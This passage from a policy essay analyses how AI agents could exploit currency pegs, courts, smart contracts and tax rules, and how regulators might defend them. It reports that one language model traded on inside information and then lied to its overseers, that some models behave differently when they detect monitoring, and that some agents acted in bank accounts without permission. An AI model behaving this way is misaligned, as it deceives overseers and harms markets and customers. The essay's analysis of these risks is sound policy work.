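Suppose a set of rules has 20 gaps and the defender's reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will find all 20 only about 12% of the time. If AI raises their chance of finding each gap to 99%, they will find all 20 about 82% of the time. Better tools could therefore help the defender a great deal, provided the defender searches first and can repair what it finds. Neither condition held for the two newer smart contracts in Xiao and colleagues' study. The developers of one did not reply to the researchers' warning, and the researchers found no way to contact the developers of the other.

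This dilemma matters less for a peg, because the central bank defends a single, publicly known price. With a tax code or a large body of software, attackers first have to find a weak point, and AI agents can make that search much easier.

An agent may break rules that its owner told it to follow. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2024), who instructed a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model received inside information, traded on it, and then lied to its human overseers.

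### Who profits when an institution fails

Most institutions offer no equivalent of the short position, which let speculators profit when a currency peg broke. A plaintiff who floods a court with documents usually gains nothing if the court falls behind, and may have to wait longer for a decision. Researchers who submit many papers to arXiv want it to keep working.

Some people profit from delay. Suppose a company expects a court to order it to pay $10 million. If it can earn 5% a year on the money and the court will add only 2% in interest, it gains $300,000 from each year of delay. Someone could also bet on the shares of a company that needs a decision from an overloaded agency, much as the funds in Hong Kong bet on shares while selling the currency. But a delay's effect on a share price is harder to predict than a broken peg's effect on a currency, so this would seldom be a one-way bet.

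Courts can also refuse to allow an abuse, whereas a central bank defending a peg has to buy its currency from every seller. A judge can interpret a rule by its purpose rather than its literal wording, or stop one person from filing again. The Decoder describes a Minnesota man who used chatbots to prepare a lawsuit with 50 additional filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the lawsuit and ordered that any further filings from the man be shredded.

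Using this discretion takes time. Court staff had to read and catalogue all those documents before Schiltz could dismiss the case, and his ruling ran to 14 pages. He called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Discretion protects a court against clever readings of its rules, but a flood of filings leaves less time to exercise it. Smart contracts, by contrast, can process any number of claims, but a flawed contract will pay a thief just as it would a customer, and usually nobody can reverse the payment.

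| Institution | Fixed public terms | Limited means | Defence hurts the defender | Attackers gain by acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraUSD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed smart contract | Yes | Yes | No, it often has no defence | No, the first one takes the money |
| Federal court | Yes, for filing a case | Yes | Yes, it may turn away valid claims | Rarely, since they lengthen the queue |
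| arXiv | Partly, since moderators can refuse papers | Yes | Yes, it delays sound research | No |
| Tax relief | Partly, since courts interpret the terms | Yes | Partly, since examining returns is costly | Only if the scheme is doubtful and examinations are scarce |

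## Defending institutions against AI attackers

At a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier called the speculative attack on a peg the classic hostile contest between a central bank and traders. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) argues that AI agents could make such contests lopsided and that central banks should prepare by giving up some habits of the past thirty years. Other economists and officials want nearly the opposite on several points.

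### Who can predict whom

A central bank and the markets usually help each other. The bank explains how it will set short-term interest rates, traders adjust long-term rates to match, and the bank learns from prices what traders know about the economy. Brunnermeier says the relationship can turn hostile when the bank commits its own money, for example to hold a price or rescue a market.

His main concept is asymmetric understanding, in which one side can predict the other's reactions more reliably than the other can predict theirs. AI models can train on a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions. But an AI trader's decision rules are spread over a huge set of learned numbers that people cannot yet translate into reasons. AI traders could then estimate what the bank would do if its currency fell by 5%, while the bank could not tell how they would respond to a rate rise.

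Brunnermeier compares this with a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake. He fears that traders could similarly manoeuvre a central bank into having to provide support, and that officials would understand the trap only afterwards.

The claim conflicts with Danielsson and Uthemann's point that policymakers often do not know what they will do until a crisis comes. But an attacker doesn't need to be sure. The bet against the peso made money on average if the chance of the peg breaking was above 3.2%, so a model that can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance is useful.

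Central banks can use AI too, but Brunnermeier expects traders to keep the advantage. He does not measure that advantage, and he lists developing a measure of the gap between human and AI understanding as future work. He also calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh these risks.

### Openness or secrecy

Yang's simulations support openness. His learning traders attacked in about 61% of rounds when their estimates of the peg's weakness were precise, and in 67% when their estimates were poorest. Openness also makes it harder for a central bank to build up hidden commitments, as Thailand's did.

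A central bank cannot easily improve traders' private estimates, but it might help by releasing detailed accounts without a headline figure, so that traders analyse them separately and make different errors. This would fail if they all used the same AI model to read the accounts.

Brunnermeier argues that a predictable central bank "arms the opponent". Suppose traders know the bank will buy a bond, now priced at 100, whenever it falls to 90. Lenders can then safely lend 90 against each bond. Without that promise, they would fear a fall to 70 and lend only 70.

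| | No promise | Promised floor of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds a fund can hold with $1bn of its own | $3.3bn | $10bn |
| Amount the fund borrows | $2.3bn | $9bn |
| Lenders' loss if the price falls to 70 anyway | none | $2bn |

The promise makes the bond look safer, so the fund borrows more, and breaking the promise would then hurt the fund's lenders too. The central bank may also hesitate to raise interest rates, because that would lower bond prices. Brunnermeier calls this financial dominance and warns that large traders could create it deliberately. Something similar happened unplanned in Thailand, where companies that trusted the peg borrowed so many dollars that abandoning it became ruinous.

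Central banks have traditionally limited such behaviour by staying vague about whether they would help. Brunnermeier thinks this "constructive ambiguity" will stop working, because AI agents can infer an unstated rule from a bank's past actions. He thinks only genuine randomness within announced limits will prevent the agents from predicting what the bank will do. He also considers separate press conferences for people and machines, but expects them to help only partly.

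Randomness could easily backfire on a peg. Suppose a government can either announce that it will spend $30 billion defending the peg or secretly pick a limit between $20 billion and $40 billion, with every amount equally likely. If traders together sell $21 billion, they have a 5% chance of breaking the peg under the random limit and no chance under the announced one. They attack if their chance of success is at least what they need to break even.

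| Break-even probability | Sales needed, known limit | Sales needed, random limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | $30bn | $20.6bn |
| 32% | $30bn | $26.4bn |
| 70% | $30bn | $34bn |

When the bet is cheap, even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile, so the lottery weakens the peg. It helps the defender only if the attacker's break-even probability is above 50%. The government would also have to stop at the limit it had drawn, even if a little more money would save the peg. Randomness works better as a defence when an attacker needs to know an exact threshold, such as the price fall that triggers a trading halt.

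### Automatic support or blunt rules

AI agents could start a run before officials have time to meet, so Danielsson and Uthemann favour facilities that provide support automatically once markets reach preset conditions. They also want supervisors to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms.

Automatic support, such as a credit line large enough to make an attack pointless, can prevent a run without spending anything. A supervisor could also use the links between systems to find a problem that no single firm can see. For example, it could ask ten funds' systems what they would do if a bond fell by 5%. If each would sell $2 billion and other investors could buy only $12 billion, the supervisor would know about the $8 billion shortfall before the bond fell. The answers would have to be reliable, but Brunnermeier cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently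 when they detected signs of monitoring or testing.

Brunnermeier prefers simple rules that leave no room for exceptions. Each extra condition in a rule gives a more capable opponent something else to exploit, and officials who decide case by case will follow patterns that AI can learn. He draws on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. In Carroll's model, the contract that guarantees the employer the most in the worst case pays the employee a fixed share of output. Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and he calls this a retreat.

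A simple rule leaves attackers fewer details to exploit, but it also makes the institution's response easy to calculate. TerraUSD and Hong Kong's currency board both had simple, strict rules. Hong Kong's was about as simple and strict as a central bank can follow, yet in 1998 the authorities believed that funds were using it to push up interest rates and profit from falling shares.

Hong Kong then introduced automatic overnight lending to banks, which is close to what Danielsson and Uthemann recommend. The lending worked because it reduced the jump in interest rates that an attacker would want to cause. It was also hard to abuse, since banks could borrow only against securities fully backed by US dollars. An automatic promise to buy falling bonds has neither advantage, because sellers can trigger it and may sell bad assets to the central bank.

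Before publishing any automatic rule, a defender could calculate how much someone would gain by triggering it on purpose, including through bets in other markets. The two sides could agree on this test. A supervisor's own AI would be well suited to searching for profitable ways to trigger the rule.

Hong Kong also bought shares, which no rule had led traders to expect. Brunnermeier likewise proposes that central banks sometimes act directly, for instance by directing credit, instead of relying on markets to pass on their policy. Even if seldom used, this power could discourage traders from trying to hold a central bank hostage. The journalist Ann Saphir reports that Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and many of his counterparts would prefer to avoid direct intervention in credit markets and larger central bank balance sheets.

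### Halts or separate markets

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need a safeguard, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues also make a case for circuit breakers. In their study, learning programs acting as investors pulled their money out of sound funds, and a pause would give people time to notice the mistake and overrule the programs.

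Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped in flash crashes, but thinks AI traders could exploit them. The traders could sell ahead of a halt, as in the magnet effect. They could also cause a halt to trap a rival, or take positions that will profit when trading resumes.

He considers a kill switch for AI trading more dangerous. Suppose AI firms do 80% of the buying in a market, and a sale of $1 billion normally lowers prices by 1%. If a regulator switches those firms off, a fifth of the buying remains, and the same sale might lower prices by 5%. The shutdown would also interrupt trades that firms were using to limit risk. Regulators who foresaw these effects would not dare to use the switch.

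His alternative is to divide the market in advance, with one venue for fast AI trading and another for slow, simple orders. People could keep trading in the slow venue if the fast one failed, and regulators could let essential business move there. This would make a kill switch more credible, but it would also make prices in the slow venue more sensitive to each sale, even in calm periods. If a fifth of the buyers used that venue, a given sale would move prices there about five times as much as in an undivided market.

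Thailand's division of the baht market in May 1997, which opened a price gap of up to 10%, is a rough precedent for separating AI traders from human ones. If prices differed between an AI venue and a slower human one, anyone who could trade in both could similarly profit, including a person who followed an AI model's instructions. Brunnermeier expects many of these part-human traders, whom he calls "AI-centaurs", and regulators would have trouble keeping them out of the human venue.

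A central bank defending a peg would also have to decide where to offer its fixed price. If it offered the price only in the slow venue, sellers would drain its reserves more slowly, but the currency could fall in the fast venue, and the public might reasonably conclude that the peg had already broken.

### Controlling the agents themselves

Another defence is to make firms responsible for what their agents do. Brunnermeier suggests requiring a person to approve trades above a certain size. If the limit is high, an agent can still do a lot of damage below it, for example by splitting a $1 billion sale into a thousand smaller ones. Lowering the limit would catch more of these trades, but a person approving a thousand of them in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. Approval also does little good if the person cannot understand the reason for the trade. Breeden similarly said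 that having a human check all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

Regulators could also punish harmful results without proving an agreement. This would address collusion that leaves no messages, but in an attack on a peg, regulators would struggle to tell speculators from companies protecting themselves. In Thailand, companies that bought dollars to cover their debts helped bring down the baht.

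Brunnermeier also proposes periodic auctions with random closing times, which would make it harder for colluding traders to identify and punish anyone who stopped colluding. Attackers on a peg do not need to restrain one another, and an auction might even help them sell at the same time. His proposal to require different AI designs seems more useful against attacks, because agents with different designs would be less likely to make the same errors.

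A more ambitious idea is to change what agents try to achieve. Breeden asked whether their goals could include public policy objectives. Brunnermeier suggests that agents treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want, which would give them a reason to accept human oversight. Supervisors could inspect the models that financial firms use, as they have done with some banks' risk models since 2004. But a fund that holds back from a profitable attack leaves the profit to others, so a rule on agents' goals would have to cover most of the money that could join an attack, including money abroad.

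Brunnermeier also wants supervisors to have a more capable model than any available to the public. It would help them search for weaknesses in their own rules but would not reveal when traders planned to attack, and he himself argues that a central bank's own AI would not remove the traders' advantage.

### Deposit runs by AI agents

Agents that manage ordinary savings could create a different danger by speeding up bank runs. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed this on 16 November in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

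In the threshold model, depositors run from more banks when moving a deposit is easier. Let t be the trouble of moving a deposit and g the loss a depositor avoids by leaving a bank that fails. If t is worth $40 and g is $100, the threshold 1 − t/g is 0.6, so depositors run from any bank that 60% of them or fewer could bring down. If an agent reduces the trouble to $1, the threshold rises to 0.99, even though the bank and the depositors' information haven't changed.

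Deposit insurance covers most small savers in countries such as the United States, so they have little to gain from joining a bank run. A company with millions in uninsured deposits could gain a lot, but it had good reason to act quickly even before AI. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, adds that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon.

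Deposit insurance doesn't protect a currency peg, because it normally pays a Thai saver in baht and so doesn't cover the loss from a devaluation. An agent that automatically moved savings into dollars could therefore make a peg more fragile even if every bank in the country was sound.

Barr proposed three kinds of safeguard, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026). Banks would verify that the customer explicitly consented to specific actions, technical controls would limit what agents can do, and agents would be constrained by both rules and values. Asking for consent brings back some of the effort that agents save customers, and it slows withdrawals because many customers won't answer immediately. It also makes it harder for savers to switch to a better rate.

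Banks could also pay customers more to commit their money for a fixed period. These commitments would resemble the binding promises that sharply reduced bank failures in Fu and colleagues' simulation. Savers would have to make them before a crisis, much as Chile's rule for longer loans had to apply during the boom.

### What authorities have done

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. They cover governance and the stages of developing and using AI (FSB, 2026), and include board oversight, explainability and human oversight (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). The FSB asked for comments by 22 July, including on whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI. It planned a final report for the G20 group of large economies later in the year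 (FinTech Global, *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*, 2026).

These practices mostly concern how each firm manages its own systems. A hundred funds could follow all of them, and their agents could still sell the same currency on the same day. Breeden said the question now is both whether firms use models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

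The Bank of England has started to work on this. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, April 2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament, Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

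Supervisors also survey firms directly, and the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority first asked them about their use of AI in 2019. Barr said in November that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, and Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Surveys can show when this changes, but not how different firms' agents would react to one another.

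Much of the official effort has gone into defending against cyberattacks, which Breeden called her most immediate concern. The Next Web (2026) reports that the European Central Bank told banks to tighten their defences against AI-led attack tools. In August, according to Radiocor, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that financial institutions, market infrastructures and technology companies should prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Putting cyberattacks first seems sensible while few agents trade on their own, but it leaves authorities with little evidence on defences against coordinated selling. Trading halts and Hong Kong's lending facility have been used against real sellers, though not against LLM agents. Brunnermeier offers no tests of announced randomness or separate venues for humans. The simulations under way in Europe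 would be an easy place to try both.

### Courts and tax offices

Courts cannot keep their rules secret, because people have to know the law to follow it. A tax office can hide how it selects returns to examine, but Brunnermeier's argument about vagueness applies to it too. An AI adviser with 100,000 clients might notice that examinations become much more common when deductions exceed 30% of income, and then keep every client's deductions at 29%.

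A lottery would remove that pattern. In the earlier example of a doubtful tax scheme, a taxpayer paid $2,000 to save $10,000. If the office examined one return in ten at random, the scheme would still gain $7,000 on average. It would take an additional penalty of $70,000 on those caught to eliminate that gain. Random checks therefore deter such schemes only if examinations are frequent or penalties are very large, and large penalties are hard to justify for taxpayers who disclosed an arguable scheme. Courts can assign judges at random, but they cannot decide cases that way.

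Blunt rules carry over more easily. A legislature could cap each person's total relief at $20,000 a year. This would limit the damage from schemes nobody has discovered yet, but it would also hurt people with large, genuine claims. Higher court filing fees would discourage a flood of weak cases, but they would also keep out some people whom AI has helped to bring valid ones.

A court cannot halt filings the way an exchange halts trading, but it could create a separate queue for cases without lawyers. Like separate markets, separate queues have a drawback. In the queue model, a court that can resolve 100 cases a month and receives 90 has room for 10 more. If it splits its staff and cases equally between two queues, each has room for only 5 more, and the average delay doubles in both. The split would still protect cases with lawyers from a surge in filings without lawyers.

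For tax law, the most promising proposal is probably for supervisors to use their own AI. Brunnermeier says that AI can check thousands of laws and rulings for consistency and help test new rules as officials draft them. A legislature could use it to search a bill for loopholes before passing it. The tests on tax schemes suggest that experts would still have to review the results. But a false alarm at the drafting stage takes up only an expert's time, while an unnoticed loophole can cost the government revenue until the legislature amends the law.
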